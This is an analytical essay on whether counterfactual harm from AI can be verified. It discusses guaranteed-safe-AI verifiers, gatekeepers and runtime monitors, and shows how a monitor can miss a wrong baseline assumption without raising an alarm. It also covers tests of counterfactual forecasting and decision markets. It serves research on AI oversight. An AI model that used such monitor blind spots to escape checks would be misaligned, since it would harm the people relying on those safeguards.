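A safety proof that uses the worst value of q needs a model of what an adviser or a competitor could have done, but not an estimate of what they would have done. In guaranteed safe AI, the verifier proves that the AI system meets the safety specification relative to the world model. If the specification limits harm, the proof shows that harm stays within the limit in every case the model allows. If the real baseline isn't among those cases, a person can lose more than the limit permits even though the proof is valid.

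*The Singapore Consensus on Global AI Safety Research Priorities* (2025) describes formal verification as a 100% guarantee "given specified assumptions". It adds that current methods can't give strong assurances about how the most advanced AI systems will behave.

### The model behind the proof

Dalrymple and colleagues rank world models by how much safety each kind would provide if someone managed to build it:

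| Level | World model |
|---|---|
| 0 | None, so assumptions about the world stay implicit in the AI's training data |
| 1 | A trained simulator whose workings nobody can inspect |
| 2 | A machine-learned generator of causal models, which people test by checking whether it gives enough weight to models from the scientific literature |
| 3 | Causal models that human experts have fully audited |
| 4 | Models formally verified as sound simplifications of the laws of physics |
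| 5 | None, because the specification has to hold in every possible world |

A system can have a rigorous model of its sensors and a weaker one of the people around it, and a harm comparison usually depends on the weaker one. In the paper's example of a medical diagnosis system, the world model covers the human body and environmental factors. The paper doesn't list the clinician, whose response determines whether the advice has any effect.

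Dalrymple and colleagues allow specifications to contain counterfactual queries, which the reward functions used to train AI systems typically can't express. *Safeguarded AI*, Ammann's May 2026 statement of a British research programme's aims, gives the example of an upper limit on the probability of a harmful outcome "relative to a do-nothing counterfactual". If this limits the rise in the probability of death, both of the treatments that raise survival from 50% to 80% pass easily. If it limits the probability of killing someone who would have lived, the figure is 0 for treatment 1 and 10% for treatment 2. To check the second kind of limit, the verifier needs a model of how each patient's outcome with treatment relates to their outcome without it.

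The world model also has to cover people. Dalrymple and colleagues doubt that anyone could build a model of human behaviour that is both accurate and understandable, and they note that such a model would itself amount to a human-level AI. They propose set-valued models instead, which list the behaviours a person might show without giving them probabilities. The verifier has to show that the specification holds for every behaviour listed. For example, a pedestrian at the kerb might wait, walk or run, and a self-driving car passes verification only if it avoids her in all three cases. This is an attractive idea because nobody has to predict which she will choose, and such predictions are unreliable.

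### Where the programme stands

Britain's Advanced Research and Invention Agency (ARIA) has backed the Safeguarded AI programme with £59 million. The programme began in 2024 under David Dalrymple and ends in 2027. The original plan was to show that AI could work in safety-critical settings under mathematical guarantees, and so build support for a "gatekeeper" that lets a powerful AI act only once its output has passed verification.

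The plan has since narrowed. The programme stopped selecting a team to develop specialised AI for this work because, as Dalrymple explained in ARIA's *AI progress and a Safeguarded AI pivot* (2025), general models were improving so fast that they would probably acquire the needed abilities anyway. The programme then dropped a planned funding call for systems that combine software with physical processes and turned mainly to cybersecurity, according to its web page, ARIA's *Safeguarded AI*. ARIA is now spending £22 million on eight projects that test whether AI can help produce proofs for production-grade software and hardware. Nora Ammann, who has taken over as director, thinks timely international agreement on gatekeepers has become less likely.

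Cybersecurity is a sensible place to start, but it avoids the problem of baselines. Dalrymple's leading idea for a demonstration in late 2025 was a formally verified firewall. Its specification can list the traffic that must never get through, and nobody has to work out what would have happened without the firewall. Even complete success would provide little evidence that anyone can prove a limit on harm relative to a simulated baseline. The programme lists energy, transport and healthcare, where such comparisons matter more, as possible later applications.

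### Worst cases in a comparison

In the housing example, the AI's work is worth 50 to the applicant. Without it, the outcome would have been worth 80 if the adviser had stepped in and 0 if not. A set-valued model includes both possibilities, so the worst-case harm is 80 − 50 = 30, whatever the true value of q.

If the specification limits harm to 20, the verifier rejects the action. The actual expected harm is 30q, which is below 20 whenever q is below two thirds. When q is 0.1, the AI's expected harm is 3 and its expected benefit is 45, but the verifier still blocks the action. Doing nothing always passes because it is the baseline, so its harm is 0 by definition, even if it leaves the applicant with 0 instead of 50.

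A compromise is to let the world model return a set of probability distributions, as the formal definition from Dalrymple and colleagues allows. If evidence shows that q is at most 0.6, the worst-case harm is 18 and the AI may act. But the 0.6 has to come from a source such as a study of how often advisers take on applications, and the verifier can't check that bound.

A critic argued similarly, in the comments under an online announcement of the paper by Dalrymple and colleagues, that a cautious world model that can't distinguish safe code from code with an undiscovered security flaw would never let any code run. The critic concluded that caution alone doesn't achieve much and that the main difficulty is making the model good at prediction. Someone replied that the model has to predict only the variables that matter to the specification. The critic answered that those variables can depend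 on almost anything else in the world. The critic seems to be right about q, which is a single number but depends on the charity's budget, its staff and how they see the AI.

### One person in two runs

A second difficulty is that even an inert action can have a high worst-case harm. Suppose the applicant has a neighbour whose help may be worth anything from 0 to 80, and the AI does something inert, such as saving a copy of a file. To measure harm, the verifier compares a run of the model with the action and a run without it. If the neighbour may behave differently in the two runs, the worst case is that she gives no help in the run with the action and help worth 80 in the run without it, so the action has a worst-case harm of 80. Doing nothing also has a worst-case harm of 80 if the verifier compares two runs in which the AI does nothing.

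Fresh random draws made the inert pill look harmful in the same way. A worst-case verifier makes this error worse because it uses the most unfavourable pair of runs instead of averaging over all of them.

The obvious remedy is to require the neighbour to behave the same way in both runs. Formal methods can express this, since researchers there already study hyperproperties, which are conditions on several runs taken together, and Dalrymple and colleagues include them among the things a specification may contain. But "the same way" can mean the same choice or the same rule for choosing. The difference matters as soon as the neighbour notices something, even if it is only a letter with the AI company's logo on it:

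| What the model assumes about the neighbour | Worst-case harm if she notices nothing | Worst-case harm if she sees the letter |
|---|---|---|
| She may behave differently in each run | 80 | 80 |
| She makes the same choice in both runs | 0 | 0 |
| She follows the same rule in both runs, and it may be any rule | 0 | 80 |
| She follows the same rule, and seeing the letter changes her help by at most 10 | 0 | 10 |

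Requiring the same choice in both cases is wrong for anyone who reacts to the AI. The adviser leaves the application alone because the AI has handled it. If a model assumes the adviser would also leave it alone in the baseline, the comparison will show no harm, because the model excludes the response it was meant to measure.

Requiring the same rule makes more sense and fits the paper's wording, in which the verifier checks each "behaviour profile" in the set. But if every rule is possible, the set includes "help only if there is no letter", and the worst case returns to 80. To get a useful limit, someone has to assume how much a person's behaviour could change when they see something different.

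That assumption links the two worlds, as noise monotonicity and counterfactual stability do. A trial that randomly sends the letter to some neighbours would show its average effect on their help, but not that it changes each neighbour's help by at most 10, because some might give 40 more and others 40 less. The proof would therefore assume that the neighbour is steadier than anyone has been able to observe.

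### How reliable the second run is

Dalrymple and colleagues accept that a world model can be wrong, and a footnote in their paper gives a simple way to allow for it. Suppose the specification covers n steps, and the probability that the model goes wrong is at most ε at each step. If the verifier has proved that the AI meets the specification in the model, we should believe that it will do so in reality with a probability of at least

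(1 − ε)ⁿ.

With ε = 0.0001 and 1,000 steps, a proof that no harm can occur in the model supports only about 90% confidence that none will occur in the world.

The formula covers one run. A harm comparison needs the model to be right about the baseline as well, and if errors in the two runs are independent, the probability that both are right is (1 − ε)²ⁿ:

| Steps | One run | Two runs |
|---|---|---|
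| 10 | 0.999 | 0.998 |
| 100 | 0.990 | 0.980 |
| 1,000 | 0.90 | 0.82 |

Whether the errors in the two runs are independent makes little difference. The last figure would be 0.90 if the same errors always affected both runs, and 0.81 if they never coincided. The figure is also conservative, because an error that shifts both runs equally may cancel out in the comparison.

It matters more whether ε is as small in the baseline. If it is 0.001 there, ten times larger, the baseline run has only a 0.37 probability of being right, and the probability that both runs are right falls to 0.33. Developers can estimate ε for the real course of events by comparing the model's predictions with what happens. *Foundation World Models for Agents that Learn, Verify, and Adapt Reliably* (2026) argues for AI agents that refine and formally check their world models as they interact with their environment. But when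 an agent has acted in a case, it never interacts with the baseline for that case.

The same gap limits runtime monitoring, the practice of checking the world model against incoming observations while the AI is running. Dalrymple and colleagues recommend switching to a trustworthy backup system when the model and the observations disagree, since just turning off the controller of a moving car would be dangerous. Monitoring is a good safeguard against errors about what actually happens. But suppose the world model falsely assumes that no adviser would have taken on these applications, so q is 0 in the model and 0.75 in reality. The verifier proves that harm is 0. The AI files an application, the adviser sees no need to act, and the monitor records exactly what the model predicted. This can happen ten thousand times without an alarm, even though the expected harm is 22.5 each time.

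A monitor can still catch errors in facts that the two runs share. If the charity closes, the monitor can detect it, and the developer can lower q. The developer could also withhold the AI from 1,000 randomly chosen applicants. If advisers then helped 750 of them, it could estimate q at 0.75, give or take about 3 percentage points. But that estimate is only an average, and it applies to the charity as it is today, not as it would be if nobody had released the AI.

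### The critics and Ammann's replies

Andrew Dickson argues in *Limitations on Formal Verification for AI Safety* that proofs apply to systems of symbols, not to the physical world. His example is the Perseverance rover, which landed on Mars in 2021. Engineers had used formal verification to show that the lander's software wouldn't fail because of its own bugs, but nobody had proved anything about the landing itself. Dickson cites an analysis that attributes about 20% of the risk of failure in Mars missions to software, so even perfect software would leave the other 80%.

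Low harm is harder to prove when it depends on how people respond. Dickson points out that to prove a chatbot's reply won't spread misinformation, one would have to know whether it will end up on social media, in a political speech or in an email to a stranger. The developer doesn't know who will read the reply, so they don't know whose mind to model. Comparing the reply with a baseline means also modeling everyone who would have read something else instead.

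Zac Hatfield-Dodds, who has maintained a widely used software-testing tool, likes formal verification but thinks its advocates claim too much for it. In the talk *Formal Verification is Overrated*, he objects that a proof relative to a world model doesn't solve the problem because "you've just moved it around a bit". Someone still has to show that the model matches the world, and he would rather spend that time working out directly what could go wrong.

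Ammann's *In response to critiques of Guaranteed Safe AI* replies that a model can be sound without being exact. A model that predicts only that a temperature will stay below 50 degrees can be right without anyone knowing the exact temperature. It also doesn't need the complete data on starting conditions that Dickson considers impossible to obtain. The guarantee itself can be a proven upper limit on the probability of an accident. *A list of core AI safety problems*, which defends a similar plan, likewise promises limits on probability, not proof that a catastrophe is impossible.

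This answer works well when the specification concerns a single run, but less well when it compares two. Suppose a sound model puts the temperature between 20 and 50 degrees with the AI, and also between 20 and 50 without it. Both statements can be true and useful, but the AI could still have raised the temperature by 30 degrees, lowered it by 30 or done nothing. The model has to be sound about how the two runs are connected to give a sound limit on the difference. Unknown starting conditions are less of a problem, because both runs start from the same state and some of the uncertainty cancels out.

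A commenter who broadly agreed with Hatfield-Dodds asked Ammann how anyone could build a sound over-approximation of human psychology, meaning a model that certainly includes everything a person might do. Including every possible behaviour is easy, but then the verifier would approve almost nothing that depends on people. Excluding a behaviour requires knowing that it can't happen. Another commenter suggested a way round this, based on Ammann's idea of requiring a proof that the AI's answer is the only correct one. The AI could then only give that answer or decline, and its choice would convey at most one bit of information. People might be safe from manipulation as long as the total number of bits stays small.

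Limiting the number of bits in an answer may well make manipulation harder, but it doesn't limit the harm that can follow from an honest answer. "Drug" or "no drug" is one bit, and a clinician's response to it can decide whether a patient lives.

Dickson expects guarantees to cover short periods at best. Ammann thinks short guarantees can be enough, and describes a design in which an advanced controller runs only as long as a simpler backup could still bring the system back to safety. The verifier then has to check only about two steps ahead. Reliability stays high over such short periods, and the formula gives 0.998 even for two runs of 10 steps. But harm to people often arrives late. A housing application may take months to succeed or fail, so a proof that covers two days will miss the result.

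Repeated short comparisons also move the baseline. Suppose a monthly proof shows that running the AI for one more month, rather than stopping now, leaves a person at most 1 unit worse off in the long run. After two years, the person may be 24 units worse off than if the AI had never started, because each month's baseline includes the effects of all the months before. The backup controller doesn't prevent this, because the safe state it can return a system to may be worse than the one the person would otherwise have been in.

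Ammann's best reply, at least for this problem, is that a specification can forbid certain states. Dalrymple and colleagues give the example of a DNA synthesiser that provably cannot make certain pathogens. Such a proof avoids the comparison problem because it needs no baseline or second run, and a monitor can check whether the machine has entered a forbidden state. But the proof doesn't limit counterfactual harm. Suppose the rule is that no applicant may end up with less than 40. The AI's 50 always passes, even when the adviser would have got the applicant 80, and a result of 30 breaks the rule when the applicant would otherwise have got nothing.

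In an appendix, Dalrymple and colleagues outline a definition of harm that lies between these two approaches. Following Beckers and colleagues, they count an outcome as harm only if it is below a default level of utility and a different action would have led to a better outcome. With a default of 40, the AI's outcome of 50 harms nobody, whatever the adviser would have done. With a default of 60, whether it does harm depends on the adviser's response. So a proof that nobody falls below the default rules out harm in this sense without any baseline run. Someone still has to choose the default, and a person who drops from 80 to 50 may not accept 40 as the right choice.

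Ammann concedes that guaranteed safe AI is less suited to chatbots and to problems that depend on what individual people do, unless their behaviour averages out over large numbers. Electricity grids and supply chains are better candidates. A grid operator needs to know the total demand of a million households, and unusual use by one household hardly changes that total. A model of the grid could therefore give a credible limit on how many more power cuts a city would have with an AI controller than without one. Proving that the AI didn't cause the particular power cut that spoiled a shop's stock would be much harder if that depends on what the engineer on duty would have done that night.

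## Testing counterfactual predictions where the answer is known

No one can check a claim about what the engineer on duty would have done on the night of a power cut, but researchers can test the method behind the claim on similar questions whose answers are known. They can rerun a simulation with one thing changed and compare the outcome with the method's prediction, or check whether the method predicts the result of a past experiment that was withheld from it.

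### Re-running a game

Intelligence agencies rely on counterfactuals whenever they review a failure. A review might conclude, for example, that analysts would have avoided a mistake if they had double-checked their assumptions. According to IARPA's *Forecasting Counterfactuals in Uncontrolled Settings (FOCUS)*, there had been little research on how often such conclusions are right. IARPA, which funds research for the US intelligence agencies, set up the FOCUS programme to fill this gap. Nobody can re-run real history, so IARPA had hundreds of people make predictions about complex simulations.

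The psychologist Philip Tetlock, known for tournaments in which people forecast world events, worked on one of the competing teams. According to Luckbox's *The Superforecasters*, he was joined by some "superforecasters", people who had done unusually well in his earlier tournaments. In the 80,000 Hours interview *Prof Tetlock on why accurate forecasting matters for everything*, he said that people tend to invent whatever counterfactuals suit them. American conservatives are sure the Cold War would have continued without Ronald Reagan, while liberals are sure it would have ended much the same way. He compared this to running a clinical trial and making up the data for the control group.

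In the part of FOCUS that Tetlock's team worked on, AI players completed games of Civilization V, a strategy game about rival nations. Forecasters read a report of the whole game and then predicted how it would have gone if something had been different at, say, turn 100. They couldn't use machine learning, look at the game's code or run the alternative, so they were in roughly the same position as an analyst looking back at a real crisis. The organisers knew what happened in the alternative game, so they could score the answers. While the work was still going on, Tetlock had the impression that some people who knew the game well forecast badly, and that others did reasonably well with simple statistical rules.

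Widmer, Summerville and colleagues (2021), in *A Crowd of 'Crowds Within'*, report on another FOCUS team, which used five other simulations. Participants worked in groups of three for 12 hours over six days. They studied what had happened in the original runs, drew up a causal model with at least five factors, made a forecast, discussed it and revised it. Widmer and colleagues then compared ways of combining the three members' forecasts:

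| Way of combining the forecasts | Change in error compared with equal weights |
|---|---|
| Include each person's first forecast as well as the revised one | −0.0066 |
| Give more weight to people who followed the method closely | −0.0052 |
| Give more weight to people with high numeracy and reasoning scores | −0.0023 |
| Give more weight to people who were accurate about factual outcomes | +0.0019 |
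| Give more weight to people whom their teammates trusted | +0.0034 |

These differences are small, and some could be chance. Still, the fourth row shows that giving extra weight to factual accuracy made the groups' counterfactual forecasts slightly worse. That is a concern for anyone who wants to pick an expert on counterfactuals by how well they predict real events.

A third team, McDermott, Veinott and colleagues (2021), in *Developing an Adaptive Framework to Support Intelligence Analysis*, built five versions of its method for five sets of challenges. They rightly present this as flexibility, but it also means that a score from one simulation applies only to the version built for it. A real institution would need a sixth version, which would not have been scored.

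IARPA now says that FOCUS helped analysts "correctly answer" how history would have been different. The simulations can support that claim only for simulated history, because nobody has the answers for real history to check against.

Even in a game, re-running doesn't automatically give the right answer for a single case. Civilization's AI players make some choices at random. If the second run draws new random numbers, the game may end differently for reasons unrelated to the change at turn 100, which is the inert-pill error again. Reusing the same list of random numbers only partly solves this. If the change causes one extra battle, that battle uses a number that determined something else in the first run, and from then on the same numbers determine different events. A programmer can prevent this by tying each random number to a particular event, but must then decide which events in the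 two games count as the same. Averaging over many runs avoids the problem, but it gives an interventional quantity rather than the answer for a single game.

### Branching a saved game

Lee, Merrill and Karger (2026), in *ForecastBench-Sim*, test language models in a similar world. They use Freeciv, a game modelled on the Civilization series, with rule-based AI players. The forecaster gets a report of the game up to turn 60 and predicts, for example, how many cities a nation will have at turn 240. For questions about interventions, the program takes these steps:

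1. It copies the saved game at the turn from which the forecast starts.
2. It changes one thing in the copy, such as making a nation a republic or adding 500 gold to its treasury.
3. It continues the changed game and scores the forecast against what happens there.

Lee and colleagues first scored nine models from 2025 on 4,655 yes-or-no questions, without any change to the game. The models' average Brier scores ranged from 0.220 to 0.313, where saying 50% every time would score 0.25. The average across all nine worsened from 0.205 for events 30 turns ahead to 0.264 for events 210 turns ahead. The models understood the reports, since they made almost no mistakes about facts stated in them. Ten people also answered 24 questions about numbers of cities, technologies and gold. Their combined forecast had an error of 0.154, compared with 0.152 for spreading the probability evenly over all the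 answers. A sample of only ten people from the general population shows little about what trained forecasters could do.

On the questions about interventions, telling the nine models about the change brought their forecasts closer to what happened in the changed game. The average gain was between 0.029 and 0.057 for the republic intervention and between 0.013 and 0.062 for the gold intervention. But in one check, describing the change made another model's forecasts worse. Opus 4.5 scored 0.169 (lower is better) with no "if" clause, 0.165 with an "if" clause that changed nothing, and 0.360, far worse than guessing, with one that described the switch to a republic. Lee and colleagues conclude that the model responds to the content of the change and not just to the word "if", which seems right. They describe the intervention results as demonstrations, and two interventions are too few to support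 a stronger claim.

These questions are also not fully counterfactual, because the models are not given the ending of the unchanged game and so cannot use it as evidence about the changed one. The FOCUS forecasters, by contrast, had the whole original game, as an investigator has the records of a patient's death.

Skill at forecasting in Freeciv overlaps somewhat with skill at forecasting real events, though part of the overlap may just be that more capable models do better at most things. Across 30 models, the ranking in Freeciv correlated at 0.43 with the ranking on a benchmark of real-world forecasts. The correlation was 0.63 for game events 30 turns ahead but only 0.17 for those 150 turns ahead. Both rankings are based on questions about what will happen. No real-world benchmark scores predictions about what would have happened, so nobody can calculate the correlation needed to support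 a claim about harm.

### Simulated societies and simulated planners

*The Ground Truth program* (Naugle, Russell and colleagues, 2022) describes a programme at DARPA, the US military's research agency, that used four simulated societies, including a town of up to 10,000 people and a region hit by hurricanes. The builders of each society knew all the causes at work in it. Separate research teams studied the societies as social scientists would, by requesting surveys, interviews and experiments. The teams then had to identify the causes, make predictions and propose policies. Some predictions were counterfactual, such as how popularity would change if the richest 10% lost $500.

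*What can simulation test beds teach us about social science* (Naugle, Krofcheck and colleagues, 2022) reports that the two teams that completed the programme found at most 27% of the true causal links, and that at most 43% of the links they proposed were real. The share of predictions within an acceptable range varied from 4% to 75%.

A team at Johns Hopkins University got the lowest of those scores in its second round with the simulated town, although all of its policy proposals in that round succeeded. The two results are compatible because the questions were different. This matters for harm claims because a hospital may have a well-founded policy for using an AI system and still be unable to say what would have happened without it.

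Naugle (2020), a presentation of early results, found no clear sign that teams with a better understanding of the causes predicted better, and suggested that the teams might not have used what they had learned. The later analysis found some evidence that causal understanding helped performance, but no evidence that more data did. Neither finding is firm, because there were only two teams and four very different simulations.

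A simpler artificial world allows a more exact test. *Outcome-Aware Agents* (Madapathi, 2026) describes an AI planner that chooses among six actions in a system of 10 or 20 variables that influence one another. The planner simulates each action for three steps, discards those that look unsafe and picks the best of the rest, or does nothing if none looks safe. Madapathi wrote the system's equations, so it is possible to compute the true consequence of every action under the same random disturbances, including the actions the planner rejects.

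The table gives each planner's unsafe choices on a scale from 0, for a planner that knows the equations, to 1, for one that assumes its actions change nothing:

| What the planner's model learns | 10 variables | 20 variables |
|---|---|---|
| A separate equation for each observed variable | 0.25 | 0.41 |
| One network for everything (best result) | 0.31 | 0.53 |
| A separate equation for each of a set of hidden variables | 0.68 | 0.90 |

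The difference between 0.25 and 0.31 is within the noise, but the advantage of separate equations was clearer when the planner had to combine two actions it had only seen one at a time (0.18 against 0.28). The last row shows that a model with the form of a causal model can do worse than one without it if its variables don't correspond to the things that actions change.

The paper also withdraws its first version's claim of a 36-fold reduction in unsafe choices. The causal model in that test had learned no causal links. The task only required knowing that setting a variable to a value gives it that value. The rival model had failed because the test used larger values than its training data. With values in the familiar range, the rival's rate of unsafe choices fell from 15.6% to 2.0%. The first version's conclusion was wrong, even though every answer in its test was known exactly, because the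 questions didn't measure what they were meant to.

Madapathi acknowledges that the new tests also favour the causal model. The model assumes that random disturbances add to the effect of the action, as the current added to the boat's motion, and in these tests they do. A planner that did well here could fail where the disturbance changes what the action does, as the boat's correction rule failed with a faulty motor.

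### A job-training trial without its control group

Real experiments can supply known answers too, at least for averages. In the mid-1970s an American programme called National Supported Work gave temporary jobs to people who had trouble finding work, such as former prisoners and women on welfare. It chose participants at random from those eligible, so it had a randomised control group. LaLonde (1986), in *Evaluating the Econometric Evaluations of Training Programs with Experimental Data*, replaced that control group with people from national surveys, as an economist without a trial would have had to do. LaLonde then applied the standard statistical corrections of the time and compared the results with the trial's.

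The trial showed that the programme had raised men's yearly earnings by about $900. Comparing the same participants with one of the survey groups suggested that it had lowered them by more than $15,000, because the men in the survey had been much better off to begin with. Corrections removed most of this gap, but the corrected estimates still varied widely and many had the wrong sign. The usual checks for a badly specified model did not reliably identify the good estimates, so an economist without the trial could have reported any of a wide range of estimates.

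Dehejia and Wahba (1999), in *Causal Effects in Nonexperimental Studies*, reached a more hopeful conclusion. They matched each participant with survey members who had a similar estimated chance of being in the programme, based on their recorded traits. They included only men with two years of earlier earnings data. For these men, the trial showed a gain of $1,794, while matching and related methods gave estimates between $1,473 and $1,774.

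Smith and Todd (2005), in *Does Matching Overcome LaLonde's Critique of Nonexperimental Estimators?*, found that this success depended heavily on which men were in the sample and which traits were used to match them. Other reasonable choices again produced large errors. Methods that compared changes in earnings instead of levels did better, partly because they removed lasting differences between the programme's local labour markets and those covered by the national surveys.

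Imbens and Xu (2024) report in *LaLonde (1986) after Nearly Four Decades* that modern methods largely agree with one another once the analyst drops people who have no close counterpart in the other group. But methods that share an assumption can agree and still all be wrong if that assumption is false.

The later successes also call for caution because LaLonde's successors knew the trial's answer when they chose their methods. Even an honest researcher is likely to look harder for a mistake when an estimate comes out at −$5,000 than when it comes out near the trial's $1,800. A result is a strong test of a method only if researchers choose the method before they see the result, as the competition authority's economists did for the Swedish painkiller merger.

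Documents can serve a similar purpose where nobody ran an experiment. *Predicting the Past* (Gill, Trachtenberg and colleagues, 2025) proposes tournaments in which historians predict what certain documents show. The organisers already know the contents, for example because an archive has recently released the documents, but the participants do not. Historians could also publish predictions about files that are still closed and check them when the archives open. Britain's National Archives withholds many government papers for 20 years, so there is a steady supply of such files. These predictions concern facts, not counterfactuals, but some documents record what people planned to do. The minutes of a company's board might show what it had decided to do if anyone reported a fault in its AI system. That would test one part of a claim about how the company would have responded, though boards don't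 always carry out their plans.

### Tests in which nothing was done

In a placebo test, researchers apply a method to a case where the true effect must be zero. If the method finds an effect, something is wrong with the method or the comparison.

Studies had found much lower death rates among older people who had been vaccinated against flu than among those who hadn't. *Evidence of Bias in Estimates of Influenza Vaccine Effectiveness in Seniors* (Jackson et al., 2006) looked at the months before the flu season, when the vaccine had almost nothing to protect against. Even then, vaccinated people were 61% less likely to die. Evidently, healthier people were more likely to get vaccinated, and the studies had counted their better health as an effect of the vaccine.

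Bertrand, Duflo and Mullainathan (2004) tested a popular method of evaluating new laws in *How Much Should We Trust Differences-in-Differences Estimates?* They invented laws, assigned them at random to American states and years, and looked for effects on women's wages. Because the laws were invented, they had no effect, and a sound test would have found a significant one only about 5% of the time. The usual calculation found one in up to 45% of cases.

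Imbens and Xu used participants' earnings from before the job-training programme in the same way. The programme can't have changed those earnings, but comparisons with the survey groups still showed a difference after correction. A close match with the trial's result for later earnings could therefore be partly luck.

Placebo tests are useful for checking harm claims because, unlike in ordinary trials, both potential outcomes are known for every patient. If an action affected no one, each person would have had the same outcome without it. Suppose the hospital installs an update that changes only the version number in a log file. A method that claims to compute individual counterfactuals should return each patient's real outcome as the outcome under the old version. A simulator that redraws the background factors would fail this test, as it did with the inert pill, and so would one whose imprecise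 estimates show harm where there was none.

Passing a placebo test shows less than failing one. The same-score model and the mirror model both return the patient's real score when the action stays the same and disagree only when it changes, so the test can't distinguish them.

### Paying for forecasts in a branch nobody takes

Unlike the forecasters discussed so far, people with a stake in a decision often have reason to lie. One proposal is to pay for accuracy through a decision market. Traders bet on what will happen under each possible action, and the decision-maker picks the action with the best forecast. The market cancels bets on the other actions, since they are never taken and nobody can settle the bets.

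Cancelling those bets can reward a false forecast. Suppose a hospital is choosing between AI systems A and B. The market gives A an 80% chance of improving survival and B a 50% chance. The last trader knows that A's true chance is 80% but B's is only 10%. The hospital pays traders 100 times the amount by which they reduce the squared error of the forecast.

If the trader honestly lowers the forecast for B to 10%, the hospital chooses A, cancels the bets on B and pays the trader nothing for the information. If the trader also falsely lowers the forecast for A to 5%, the hospital chooses B, which will probably fail. The hospital then cancels the bets on A, so the false forecast costs the trader nothing, and the correct forecast for B earns the trader an expected 100 × (0.5 − 0.1)² = 16.

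Chen, Kash and colleagues (2011) solve this problem in *Decision Markets with Good Incentives*. The decision-maker has to give every action some chance of being chosen, whatever the forecasts, and divide each payment by the chance that the chosen action had. Here is the trader's expected payment if the hospital picks the system with the better forecast 90% of the time and the other one 10% of the time:

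| Rule | Honest forecast | False forecast |
|---|---|---|
| Always pick the better forecast | 0 | 16 |
| Pick it 90% of the time, with ordinary payments | 1.6 | 8.8 |
| Pick it 90% of the time and divide the payments | 16 | −40 |

Dividing the payment by the probability that an action is chosen makes up for how rarely it is chosen, so the expected payment no longer depends on which system the trader makes look better. Chen and colleagues prove that this can't work if some action has no chance of being chosen. A forecast about that action never affects anyone's payment, so a trader can say anything about it without losing money.

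The chance can be tiny, but a smaller chance means larger bets. At 10%, the hospital sometimes uses a system that it expects to fail, which lowers its average chance of success from 80% to 73%. At 0.1%, that loss is negligible, but the trader who was honest about B would win 24,000 or lose 56,000 if the hospital picked it. Few traders could cover such a bet. When one of the actions is releasing a dangerous AI system, even a 0.1% chance of doing it for the sake of honest forecasts is hard to defend.

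The random choice is a small trial, so the market rewards good forecasts of an interventional quantity. The market cannot pay for a claim about patient A, because that decision has already been made and a lottery can no longer give the other option a chance of being chosen.

### From the test to the claim

Suppose the hospital's analysts say that the AI system harmed certain patients, and that their method was right in 90% of simulated cases. How much that figure is worth depends on several likenesses:

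| | In the tests | In a claim about a new AI system |
|---|---|---|
| The question | Usually an average, or the future after a change | Often one person's past |
| The other actors | Rule-based players, or job seekers in the 1970s | People and institutions that adapt to the AI |
| The hidden influences | Often simply add to the action's effect | May change the effect itself |
| The evidence | A complete record of the game, or a research survey | Whatever the people involved wrote down |
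| The analyst's interest | A good score | Sometimes a client's verdict |

Tetlock named three ways Civilization resembles the real world: many causes interact, some steps can't be undone, and chance plays a part. He called transfer to the real world "the really big question". The three similarities are real but very general. The weather shares at least two of them, but weather forecasters aren't expected to know what a trade union would have done. Lee and colleagues warn that skill against rule-based players may not carry over to opponents who adapt. Naugle listed the usefulness of such tests for real-world problems as a question for future work.

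The best argument for relying on a track record anyway comes from Tetlock's earlier tournaments. The best forecasters gave well-calibrated probabilities for hundreds of events of the kind that intelligent people had told him were too unique to have probabilities, such as Brexit. Every case is unique in some respect, and people still learn from other cases. If a method succeeds in many different worlds that its designers had never seen, the simplest explanation is that it captures something general. For the same reason, we trust a thermometer in a place where nobody has ever measured the temperature. Courts and hospitals will also keep making counterfactual judgments whether or not anyone tests them, and a method that has passed tests designed to expose its errors is better than an expert whose accuracy has never been scored.

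However, all of Tetlock's unique events eventually had an outcome. Counterfactuals about real people never do, so none of them can be used to score a method. The thermometer works because physics gives us a reason to expect mercury to behave the same way in both places. Here, whether the test cases resemble the real ones is in dispute. Suppose the programmer of a test world paired each patient's outcomes as in the same-score model. A method that assumes this pairing would score perfectly, and one that assumes the mirror model would fail. If the programmer had chosen the mirror model, the scores would be reversed. Neither an ordinary trial nor more test worlds from the same programmer can show which of the two worlds the real patients resemble.

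Suppose the method is right 90% of the time when other people keep to their habits, but only 50% of the time when they adapt to the AI, and that nobody adapted in the test worlds. The method would then be right in about 90% of the tests, but its chance of being right in the real case would be 0.9 − 0.4r, where r is the chance that people adapted in that case. That is 0.9 if r is 0 and 0.7 if r is 0.5. We could not learn r by running more tests in the same worlds.

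The objection is much weaker for claims about groups. If the claim is that survival in the hospital would have been 3 points higher without the AI, the hospital can withhold the AI from some randomly chosen wards, have the analysts commit to a prediction, and only then show them the result. That tests the method on the same clinicians and the same AI, and it would expose an adaptation that the games left out. For patient A, a good record is still a reason to prefer the method over rivals that failed the same tests. To go further, the analysts would need evidence about how the drug works in the body and how that clinician makes decisions, which the score doesn't provide.

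## Whether there is a fact to verify and whether decisions need one

Evidence about how a clinician makes decisions can help verify what that clinician would have done only if there is a fact to verify. Suppose the AI recommended a drug, the clinician prescribed it, and the patient died, but without the recommendation the clinician's choice would have been pure chance, with nothing settling it in advance. The family thinks the clinician would not have prescribed the drug without the recommendation, and the hospital thinks the clinician would have. Philosophers disagree about whether either of them can be right.

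### If the choice was a matter of chance

David Lewis and Robert Stalnaker both judged a counterfactual by looking at possible worlds where its "if" clause is true and which otherwise resemble ours as closely as possible. According to the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Debates over Counterfactual Principles*, one of their main disagreements was over whether worlds can tie for closest. For example, a world where the clinician prescribes the drug unprompted seems as close to ours as a world where the clinician doesn't. Lewis allowed ties and counted a counterfactual as true only if its "then" clause is true in all the closest worlds, so on his view the family and the hospital are both wrong. Stalnaker ruled out ties, so on his view one of them must be right, but it may be indeterminate which because our idea of resemblance is vague.

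Lewis supported his view with an older example about the composers Bizet, who was French, and Verdi, who was Italian. It doesn't seem true that if they had been compatriots, Bizet would have been Italian, nor that Verdi would have been French. An argument from probability supports Stalnaker's view. When asked how likely it is that a coin nobody tossed would have landed heads, most people say 50%, and they say the same about tails. If each claim has a 50% chance of being true and they can't both be true, there is no chance that both are false.

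Hájek argues in *Most Counterfactuals are False* that "would" claims are false whenever the other outcome had any chance at all, which goes further than saying that an even chance leaves the matter open. Suppose the clinician had a 99% chance of prescribing the drug unprompted, and that this is enough to make it true that they would have prescribed it. Then if 1,000 clinicians were in the same position, each of them would have prescribed the drug, so all 1,000 would have. But the chance of all 1,000 doing so is 0.99¹⁰⁰⁰, or about 1 in 23,000, so by the same standard they would not all have prescribed it. Hájek runs this argument with 100 million tosses of a biased coin, and it works for any threshold short of certainty.

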